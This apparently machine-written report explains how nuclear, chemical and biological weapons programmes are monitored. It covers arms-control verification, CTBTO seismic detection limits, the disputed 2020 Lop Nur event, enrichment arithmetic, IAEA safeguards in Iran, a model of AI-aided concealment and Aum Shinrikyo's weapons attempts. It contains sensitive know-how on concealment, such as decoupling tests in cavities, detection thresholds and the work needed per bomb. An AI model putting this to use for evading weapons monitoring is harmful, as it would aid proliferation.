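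Some agreements require countries to announce harmless events in advance so that monitors can recognize them. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A 1989 agreement covered major exercises of strategic forces. A launch that follows its announced path is much less alarming than an identical unannounced one. The notice also has to reach the operators watching for launches, which did not happen with the 1995 rocket.

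Treaties that limit weapons have also let countries check the size and location of each other's whole arsenals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that under the stronger US–Russian agreements, each side declared the number, types and locations of the weapons subject to limits. The other side checked these declarations with satellites, radar tracking of test flights and inspections that mostly involved simple measurement.

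New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last of these treaties. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile, have the hosts open its nose, and count the covered warheads inside. Each missile had its own identifying number, and the two governments notified each other when weapons changed base or status. These measures gave analysts a reliable picture of normal deployment, against which an unexplained movement would stand out, but they did not directly warn of an attack.

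Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, which he says include New START's. These systems detected the few known serious violations. The record is good, but it rests on few cases and excludes any violations that went undiscovered.

Most of New START's monitoring ended before the treaty expired. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and regular data exchanges then ended. The *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) reproduces a speech in which a US official told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked forum in Geneva, that the treaty had expired on 5 February 2026. He said its data exchanges and inspections had provided "some level of verification", but argued that the treaty had become inadequate because it didn't cover Chinese weapons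 or shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has thousands.

New START's expiry ended its legal limits and any obligation to resume inspections. It also ended each side's promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal weapons from them. The satellites remain, as does the 1988 agreement on launch notices, which never depended on New START. Analysts can still use satellites to count silos, but counting the warheads inside a missile that way is far harder.

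### How the test-ban network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its Vienna-based organisation, the CTBTO, runs a global network called the International Monitoring System, which uses four technologies. The CTBTO (2026) reported on 6 February 2026 that 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities had been certified.

Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves, in which the ground moves across the wave's path. Comparing the strength of the two kinds of wave helps to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

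Hydroacoustic stations detect underwater explosions. Sound carries so far in the ocean that 11 stations are enough for the whole world. Infrasound stations detect air-pressure waves that are too low for people to hear and that travel long distances from explosions in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations filter air to detect radioactive particles, and some also measure xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test.

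Only radionuclides can show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical blast shakes the ground in much the same way. They reach monitoring stations later than seismic waves do, and less reliably. A station in Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test in 2006. Monitors found none after the 2009 test, and detected it 55 days after the 2013 test. Factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts have to compare different isotopes and trace the wind backwards to find where the gas came from.

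The seismic network detected all six North Korean tests. The organisation's magnitudes range from about 4.1 in 2006 to about 6.1 in 2017, a hundredfold increase in ground motion. The first test probably released less than one kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT). Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults*, a news report on a study in the journal *Science*, gives the 2017 test a magnitude of 6.3 on a different scale and a yield of 100 to 250 kilotons. The study counted 1,399 small earthquakes around the test mountain between 2008 and 2025, and concluded that the explosions had reactivated old faults. The tests have therefore increased the background seismic activity where monitors would look for another test.

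### Where the network's sensitivity runs out

The CTBTO puts its capability at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 0.5 kilotons, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. A standard formula for explosions packed tightly into hard rock relates the yield Y, in kilotons, to the seismic magnitude m:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For 0.5 kilotons this gives a magnitude of about 4.2. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found a similar limit by examining more than 5,000 events that the organisation had catalogued in and around the part of western China that includes the Lop Nur test site. The catalogue seems to be complete only down to a magnitude of about 4.0, and to miss a growing share of events at lower magnitudes.

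The usual detection method compares the average vibration over a short time with the average over a longer time, and registers a signal when the ratio jumps. It works for any kind of signal but does not use the signal's shape. In theory, an array of 16 sensors can detect a signal a quarter as large as one sensor can, because averaging their readings reduces random noise. Kitov also used waveform cross-correlation, which searches for signals shaped like those from a known earlier event at nearly the same spot. He estimates the gain at about a factor of ten. Cross-correlation works less well where no earlier event is close enough to serve as a template, or where the background consists of similar small earthquakes.

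A state can also weaken a test's seismic signal by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, where the gas expands before it pushes on the rock. This method is called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 National Academies report which found that the largest reduction in apparent yield on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. For harder rock, it gives an expected factor of 20 to 40. Decoupling weakens the signal without reducing the energy the bomb releases. For scale, 500 tonnes of TNT releases about as much energy as a 10-megawatt building uses in two and a half days.

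Hiding a nuclear test in an underground cavity can itself leave evidence. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton test would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so a ten-kiloton test would need a radius of about 43 metres and ten times as much excavated rock. Radioactive gas might also leak through cracks and reveal the test.

### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

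In the Geneva speech, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He gave one date, 22 June 2020, but no yield for that day's event. He also said that China had used decoupling to hide its activities.

The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna rejected the charge in an interview and cited the CTBTO's reply, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). However, the CTBTO's finding did not rule out a Chinese test, because the network might not have been able to identify one well below 500 tonnes.

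On 17 February, US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw gave more details of the alleged test, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He described a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, recorded about 450 miles (720 km) away in Kazakhstan, and said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23, part of the CTBTO's network.

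After receiving an exact time, the organisation issued a second statement, reporting that the network had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). It said that both were far below the 500-tonne level and that it could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone. The two statements are compatible, because the first concerned events that resemble a nuclear test and the second covered weak signals of any kind. They also show that the network can detect events too small for it to identify. The coordinates given for the two events are about 60 km apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, although locations for events this small can be badly wrong.

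By the formula above, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about five tonnes of TNT packed into hard rock. If the explosion was decoupled by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be between 110 and 220 tonnes, and a factor of 70 would imply about 380 tonnes. The US account is therefore arithmetically possible, but a small chemical blast or an earthquake could also have produced this magnitude, and the formula is uncertain for events this small. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, whereas Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock.

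Independent evidence hasn't settled the matter. Liang reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal at 9:18, in which the compressional waves were stronger than the shear waves. An explosion can produce that pattern, but so can an earthquake recorded at only one good station, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test, because the site is large and underground work may not be visible from above.

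Small events are common in the region. Kitov's method found 30 candidates there in the three days around the alleged test, which an analyst has yet to review. Twenty fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry, and the alleged test time of 9:18 UTC is within those hours. Kitov searched without knowing the exact time and did not single out any candidate as a test. Since the method found about ten candidates a day, a small event on 22 June is weak evidence of a test. The US case has to rest on the shape of the signal or on intelligence that Washington has not published.

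More sensors and on-site inspections could narrow the uncertainty. The treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications, including those of China and the United States. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* reports that on 30 September 2026 US scientists set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve the models they use to detect decoupled tests, in which the explosion is muffled.

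## Secret uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment offers a fairly clean test of whether preparations that use less energy are harder to detect. Bomb-makers want the same material today as in 1945, but the best machines now make it with about a fiftieth of the electricity. If energy use were decisive, programmes with the newer machines should have stayed hidden much longer than those with older ones.

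### The work needed for one bomb

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to 3–5% for most power reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran signals willingness to halt stockpile expansion, Grossi says*, anything above 20% can be thought of as a military level, although "weapons grade" usually means around 90%.

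The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so engineers separate them by their small difference in mass. They measure the effort in separative work units. The calculation gives each kilogram of uranium a value V that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

Work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

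Here P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are their shares of uranium-235.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of uranium. To produce it from natural uranium, leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, a plant would need about 6.1 tonnes of feed and 5,360 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort), usually rounded to 5,000.

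Nearly all of that work goes into the early stages. A plant that starts with uranium already enriched to 60% and leaves waste enriched to 5% needs only about 86 units per bomb, less than 2% of the total.

### Diffusion and centrifuges

In gaseous diffusion, compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more often, but each barrier changes the mixture by less than half a percent, so a plant making bomb material needs thousands of stages. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. Each centrifuge stage separates far more than a diffusion stage, and the rotor turns in a vacuum with little friction.

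Typical figures are 2,400 kilowatt-hours a unit for diffusion and 50 for centrifuges. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average power for 5,000 units a year is:

Diffusion: 5,000 × 2,400/8,760 ≈ 1,370 kilowatts

Centrifuges: 5,000 × 50/8,760 ≈ 29 kilowatts

Data from large plants support these figures. France's Georges Besse diffusion plant had a capacity of 10.8 million separative work units a year and used the output of three 900-megawatt reactors, or about 2,200 kilowatt-hours per unit. The owner of the centrifuge plant that replaced it said the new plant used about 50 times less electricity. A secret plant would probably have cruder machines, but even if it used four times as much electricity per unit as a commercial centrifuge plant, it would draw only about 115 kilowatts.

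Diffusion and centrifuge plants look very different from outside. The wartime K-25 diffusion building in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about 800 metres long, and diffusion plants of that size needed large cooling systems and power lines. A centrifuge plant making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year might use about 1,000 of Iran's newer machines, each doing about five separative work units a year. It could fit into a large supermarket and needs no cooling towers. By the inverse-square law, a heat sensor that could just detect the diffusion plant would have to be about seven times closer to detect the centrifuge plant.

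However, 1.4 megawatts does not stand out either, because many ordinary factories use as much power. In 1983 Argentina surprised US intelligence by announcing that it had secretly built a diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu.

### Leaks, purchases and construction

Centrifuges leak very little because the gas inside them is below atmospheric pressure, so a crack mostly lets air in. Air and soil samples are more likely to reveal the separate plant that turns uranium into gas, where workers handle tonnes of material at higher pressure. But that plant leaks natural uranium, which many countries process legally.

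Krypton-85 helps to detect plutonium production, the other route to a bomb. Used reactor fuel contains this radioactive gas, which escapes when chemists dissolve the fuel to extract plutonium. Filters don't stop it, so monitors may be able to detect it far downwind, although large commercial reprocessing plants have raised the background level. Uranium enrichment releases no krypton-85, so failing to detect the gas doesn't help rule out a secret centrifuge plant.

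Purchases can reveal an enrichment programme before it has any uranium that could leak and be detected. Centrifuges need high-strength metal or carbon fibre, vacuum pumps, and frequency converters to control their motors. Each has civilian uses, but few civilian buyers want all of them in the sizes centrifuges require. In October 2003, US and allied agencies diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. A single type of item is much weaker evidence. In 2002, US analysts mistook Iraq's rocket tubes for centrifuge parts.

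Building an underground plant requires cutting tunnels and piling up rock, often for years. Satellites can photograph this work, but its purpose is harder to establish. Asharq Al-Awsat's *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش* reports that in November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, found rapid construction inside a mountain at Behjatabad in Iran. The group thought the site might be for missiles or other weapons but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the country has underground sites because of the threat of US and Israeli attack. After two bombing campaigns that explanation is plausible, so a new tunnel is weaker evidence of a secret weapons programme than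 it once was.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA's inspections and records, known as safeguards, are meant to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is 8 kg for plutonium, soon enough to act. The time allowed depends on how close the material is to use in a bomb. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports more than 14,000 days of fieldwork in a year at over 1,400 facilities.

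Inspectors check a plant's books as an auditor checks a warehouse. They calculate

Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

and compare the result with the measurement error. In a reactor they can count fuel rods. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that diversion is harder to detect in plants that handle material in bulk, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has an error of 1%, or 80 kg. To detect a loss with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the error, or 260 kg, which is enough for more than 30 bombs. More frequent balances, cameras and seals reduce the problem, but they don't remove it.

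An enrichment plant's operator can also cheat without any declared uranium going missing, by enriching it further than declared. Environmental sampling is a good check on this. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the share of uranium-235 in single microscopic particles. In 2003, inspectors found enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had extensively renovated it before they took samples. Iran then admitted having tested centrifuges there.

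A particle shows how far someone enriched the uranium, but not necessarily where. Much of the highly enriched uranium that inspectors found in Iran in 2003 had probably arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan. Fortune (2025) describes a years-long IAEA inquiry into uranium traces at several other Iranian sites. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had not given technically credible explanations for the traces, according to UN News (2025).

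All these methods work best at places inspectors already know about. Baker notes that the agency relies on its own limited information and voluntary tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites. The Additional Protocol, an agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997 after its failure in Iraq, makes such tips easier to follow up. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear industry, including centrifuge workshops, and must usually admit inspectors to other locations within 24 hours.

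Baker contrasts the clean record of inspections under the protocol with the record of the older system, which repeatedly missed undeclared sites. The difference may be partly due to which countries accepted the protocol. Syria and North Korea never brought it into force, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

### How five programmes came to light

The delays below run from roughly when work began to when outsiders identified it. Most of the starting dates are estimates.

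| Programme | Work began | Identified | Delay | Decisive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector, then inspectors |
| Natanz centrifuge plant, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | 2 years | An exile group, in public |
| Fordow centrifuge plant, Iran | About 2006 | By September 2009 | At most 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | Early 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside |
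| North Korea's centrifuge hall | April 2009 | November 2010 | 19 months | North Korea itself |

Iraq's programme used the most electricity per unit of enrichment work and stayed hidden the longest. Its calutrons used large magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms and separate the isotopes, which takes at least as much power as diffusion. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War but then abandoned them for bomb production, and few analysts expected anyone to try them again. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Iraq spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal open programme. After the 1991 war, an engineer who had defected described the project, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

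US analysts had seen Syria's reactor building in satellite images by 2006 but did not know what it was. The builders had disguised its shape, and the reactor had not yet run, so it gave off no heat. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the interior, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, and bombed the site that September. Inspectors later found uranium particles there.

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public when an opposition group described it at a press conference, though Western agencies may already have known about it. Those agencies had watched a second plant, at Fordow, for some time before the US, British and French leaders revealed it in 2009. They have not published all their methods, but Fordow's size was telling evidence of its purpose, because it had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make bomb material.

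North Korea's enrichment hall was inside a building at Yongbyon that satellites had photographed many times. Outsiders learned what the building contained when officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker around the hall. They told him it held 2,000 centrifuges.

These cases are evidence against energy use alone determining how long a programme stays hidden. No public account attributes any of the five discoveries to heat or power use. The switch to centrifuges may still have made a difference, because monitors had better tools for the programmes after Iraq's, including commercial satellite images and the Additional Protocol. The delays also depend on the starting date chosen. Iran's programme stayed secret for 15 years if the count starts when it acquired centrifuge designs, in about 1987. The table also omits any plant that nobody has found.

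### Iran's uranium in late 2026

Iran shows how much even well-informed monitors can lose when inspections stop. The IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily before Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which the Associated Press (2025) reports could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if enriched further.

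By November 2026 the agency had been unable to verify that stock for 17 months, although its goal for such material is one month. Grossi's report of 13 November, quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, states that the IAEA is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency also could not locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. A second war, which began in February 2026, had further damaged Iranian nuclear sites.

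Satellite images from 9 June 2025 are the best clue to where Iran's 60% enriched uranium went. They show a truck taking 18 blue containers into the tunnels at Isfahan, according to CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026), a summary of agency reports. The IAEA suspects the containers held highly enriched uranium and estimates that more than 200 kg may be in the tunnels. In March 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency had seen no sign of anyone removing it. However, inspectors have not opened the containers, and uranium gives off too little penetrating radiation for a distant sensor to check them.

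Inspectors know little about the machines Iran could use to enrich uranium. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing of Iran began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

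By the calculation above, enriching enough of the 60% stock to 90% for one bomb would need about 86 units of work. At 50 kilowatt-hours a unit, that is 4,300 kilowatt-hours, or an average of half a kilowatt over a year. Even much less efficient centrifuges would not produce a useful heat signal. This example is the strongest support for the claim that low-energy work is harder to detect. But the last step would take so little energy because Iran had already done most of the enrichment, largely at sites that inspectors were visiting.

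The remaining sources of evidence are inspectors and informants. Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* that Iran refuses to discuss renewed monitoring while the US president threatens to attack it. Since June 2025, the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme. Iran calls this appalling and suggests the offer could turn inspectors into spies for Washington.

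### A model of hiding and detecting

Allison and Herzog, whose model of how AI might help states hide bomb programmes appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in September 2025, call the gap between the two sides the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P is the ability to hide and D the ability to detect, and the index starts at −30. P follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off at 120:

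P(t) = 120/(1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g is 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19 a year, for technologies that they describe as doubling about every 36, 25 or 7 months. Detection improves in steps, from 50 to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven. They convert the gap into a probability of detection:

Pr = 0.10 + 0.90/(1 + e^(0.4·RAI))

(The exponent appears with the wrong sign elsewhere in the article.) The probability of detection never falls below 10%, because some risk of exposure always remains. The curve is very steep. Detection is 55% likely when the two sides are equal, about 98% when monitors are 10 points ahead, and 12% when they are 10 points behind.

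They then assume 0.05 attempts a year and add up the attempts that would go undetected over 10 years. In some versions the rate can rise fourfold once proliferators are far ahead. In others, governments make an early "moonshot" investment that raises detection to 82 within six years and makes the curve steeper.

| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, attempts can rise | Moonshot, attempts can rise |
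|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33% chance of at least one, and 1.44 means a 76% chance. From this, Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can keep up with moderate technological progress. If progress is very fast, they think governments would gain more from restricting the technology or giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb than from better detection.

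That last conclusion depends heavily on two assumed ceilings, 120 for hiding and 82 for detection. Because the ceiling for hiding is higher, fast enough AI improvement must eventually put hiding ahead of detection, even with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog tried ceilings for hiding from 100 to 140, all above 82. If the ceiling for hiding were 80, monitors would finish ahead no matter how fast AI improved.

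The starting point is doubtful too. At an index of −30, the formula makes detection practically certain, which is hard to reconcile with programmes that stayed hidden for years. Allison and Herzog based the steepness of the curve on the IAEA's goal of a roughly 90% chance of detecting diversion, but that goal applies to material inspectors already track, not to finding undeclared plants. They based their fastest growth rate on the doubling time of some AI capabilities, and there is little evidence that the ability to hide a centrifuge plant grows as fast.

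They estimate the rate of attempts by assuming that each of about 10 technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme. As a check, they count four programmes uncovered since 1991, or two if they leave out those that began before then. This gives a similar rate, but it counts only programmes that were discovered, so the number of attempts could be higher.

One of their policy claims also conflicts with their formula. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI progress is fastest. In the formula, risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, so the risk would fall by only about 6%.

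Their advice on timing seems sounder. They find that when concealment improves quickly, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces risk more than making it twice as large. An upgrade helps most while detection and concealment are nearly evenly matched, and that period may be short if AI progresses quickly.

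## Chemical and biological weapons production

An undeclared centrifuge plant is usually a treaty violation, but an undeclared fermenter is little evidence of a weapons program, because breweries, vaccine makers and universities all use fermenters and no treaty requires them to report to inspectors. Chemical plants fall between the two. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has required many of them to declare what they make, and inspectors visit some of them each year.

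### Hiding in industry

Chemical and biological weapons programmes can hide in civilian industry because they use its ingredients, equipment and staff. Many of the chemicals used to make weapons also go into medicines and pesticides. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote of chemical plants, "Intent cannot be inferred directly from capability." Its main concern was the smaller group of multipurpose plants, because commercial pesticide plants generally lacked the ingredients, equipment and safety procedures for making nerve agents.

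Chemical and biological programmes differ most in how much material they have to make. The office put a substantial chemical arsenal at hundreds of tons, but thought that a few kilograms of a biological agent could be militarily significant. With 300 tonnes and 3 kg as example figures, the chemical programme has to make 100,000 times as much material.

Chemical reactions don't create or destroy atoms, so all the phosphorus that enters a plant must leave it as product or waste, or remain in stock. An auditor can therefore balance inputs against outputs and stock, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. In both cases, the method is weaker at large plants. If a plant handles 20,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and its records are accurate to 1%, the error can be 200 tonnes, which is as large as some arsenals. The method is more useful for ingredients with few civilian buyers.

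Such a balance does not work for a living agent, because the agent multiplies. Thirty rounds of division turn one cell into about a billion, or a microgram of cells into a kilogram. Nobody would notice a microgram missing from a laboratory freezer, and the nutrients that feed the cells have many ordinary uses. The organisms that make poisons called toxins also multiply, although the toxins themselves do not.

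### What the 1993 study listed

The Office of Technology Assessment listed signs that might reveal each kind of programme and judged how far analysts could trust them.

| Sign | Chemical programme | Biological programme |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Clear evidence, but inspectors need to get inside | Tests can find tiny traces, possibly after work has stopped, but vaccine research may use the same organism |
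| Plant and equipment | Corrosion-resistant pipes and air purifiers are suggestive, but some weapons plants lack them | Almost all of it has civilian uses, and special containment may be absent |
| Effects nearby | Signs of exposure in workers, plants and animals | Outbreaks of disease, which also happen naturally |
| Testing and training | Visible, but similar to work with smoke screens | Easier to detect than production, but similar to work on biological pesticides |
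| Secrecy | Not listed as a sign | Too much of it may suggest an offensive purpose |

Finding a chemical agent is strong evidence of weapons production because almost no agents have civilian uses. Exceptions include phosgene, an industrial chemical, and nitrogen mustards, which doctors use to treat cancer. The Office of Technology Assessment thought several weaker signs from different sources could together be "highly suggestive of a production capability". Those signs would not show that a plant had made any weapons. The office also warned that tests that work well in a laboratory may be inconclusive at a real plant, particularly if the plant makes similar chemicals legally.

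The office was more pessimistic about biological weapons. It found no sign that clearly separates developing a weapon from developing a vaccine against it, since early research for both uses the same knowledge and techniques. A fermenter, like much of the other equipment, therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The office concluded that tracking biological weapons programmes would depend especially on spies, defectors and whistleblowers.

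Lewis and colleagues doubted that an army could hide its preparations for a biological attack, because it would need to vaccinate and train its own troops and reassure its own public. But armies also vaccinate troops for defence, as the United States did against anthrax during the 1991 Gulf War. A small group with no army to protect would not show these signs.

### Aum Shinrikyo tried both

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose members included trained chemists and doctors, tried to make both chemical and biological weapons between 1990 and 1995. Because the same group made both attempts in the same country at about the same time, they are useful for comparing the detectable signs of each kind of production.

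The biological work attracted almost no attention. In 1990 members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, and apparently nobody fell ill or noticed. In the summer of 1993, neighbours of the group's building in the Kameido district of Tokyo complained of a terrible smell, and some saw mist coming from the roof. Local officials came to investigate, but members refused to let them in. The officials kept a sample of fluid from outside the building, but they were investigating a smell and had no reason to test for a weapon.

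The mist contained anthrax bacteria but caused no known illness, because the group had used a strain used to vaccinate animals. Outsiders learned of the attempt only after police arrested members in 1995. Scientists published an analysis of the stored sample in 2001.

The chemical work gave much better warning. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring hundreds. Scientists identified the sarin within days, but detectives suspected a local man who had reported the attack and kept chemicals at home. In July, people living near the group's compound at Kamikuishiki, by Mount Fuji, complained of fumes that hurt their eyes, and plants there withered. By November, police scientists had found a breakdown product of sarin in soil from the area. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the finding on 1 January 1995.

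Sarin residue beside a compound whose neighbours had complained of fumes is strong evidence, and the police had about four months to use it. They moved slowly, partly because Japan had no law against making sarin until April 1995. Different regional police forces were also responsible for Matsumoto, Kamikuishiki and Tokyo, and none had the whole case. The police were also wary of appearing to persecute a group with legal status as a religious organisation.

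The newspaper report also alerted the group, which destroyed much of its sarin and disguised the plant. Police eventually planned raids for 22 March. The group's leaders expected the raids, and on 20 March members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

An earlier clue had emerged in Australia in 1993, when officials at Perth airport stopped members of the group who were carrying hazardous chemicals. A court fined two of them. After the Tokyo attack, Australian police found traces of sarin at a remote sheep station the group had owned.

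Aum's failures make the comparison imperfect. A successful anthrax release would have made people ill, and doctors might have recognised the disease, but only after the attack had happened. The soil sample revealed chemical production before the Tokyo attack.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance. Nearly every country has joined. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

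The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them:

- Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, and close ingredients with little other use. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a serious risk but have some commercial uses, mostly on a modest scale.
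- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and now goes into plastics.

Governments must declare plants that make more than set amounts of these chemicals, as well as many plants that make other organic chemicals. The lists address the specificity problem described earlier by applying the strictest rules to the chemicals whose presence is the strongest evidence of a weapons program. There are very few innocent reasons to have a tonne of a Schedule 1 chemical, but many to have a tonne of a Schedule 3 chemical.

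In a routine inspection, OPCW staff check that a declared plant's work matches its declaration and that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. They usually give two to five days' notice and may take samples. A portable instrument separates the sample into its components, breaks up their molecules and compares the pattern of fragments with a library of known chemicals. To protect companies' trade secrets, inspectors can set the instrument's software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two approved laboratories analyse it.

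The OPCW carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, and roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. If it chose plants at random, a plant that made weapons for a single year would have about a 5% chance of being inspected in that year. The OPCW inspects riskier plants more often, but routine inspections will not find a plant that a government never declared.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The accused country can't refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But the host can negotiate how much inspectors see, and may take up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them into the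 site.

As far as the public record shows, no country has ever requested one. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The accused country might also respond with a request of its own.

The OPCW's verification system has worked well for chemical weapons that governments declare. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, just over 72,000 tonnes of agent. Syria is the clearest test of how the system handles a government that declares only part of its arsenal.

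### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW soon doubted that the declaration was complete. Inspectors found traces of undeclared agents in their samples, and the government repeatedly changed its explanations.

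OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) explains that a 2013 decision requires the organisation to report on Syria every month. According to UN News' *Syria*, the OPCW had been unable since 2014 to confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate or complete. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. By then there was little doubt that Syria still had sarin or could make it, but inspectors did not know where the weapons were and lacked free access to the places where they might be.

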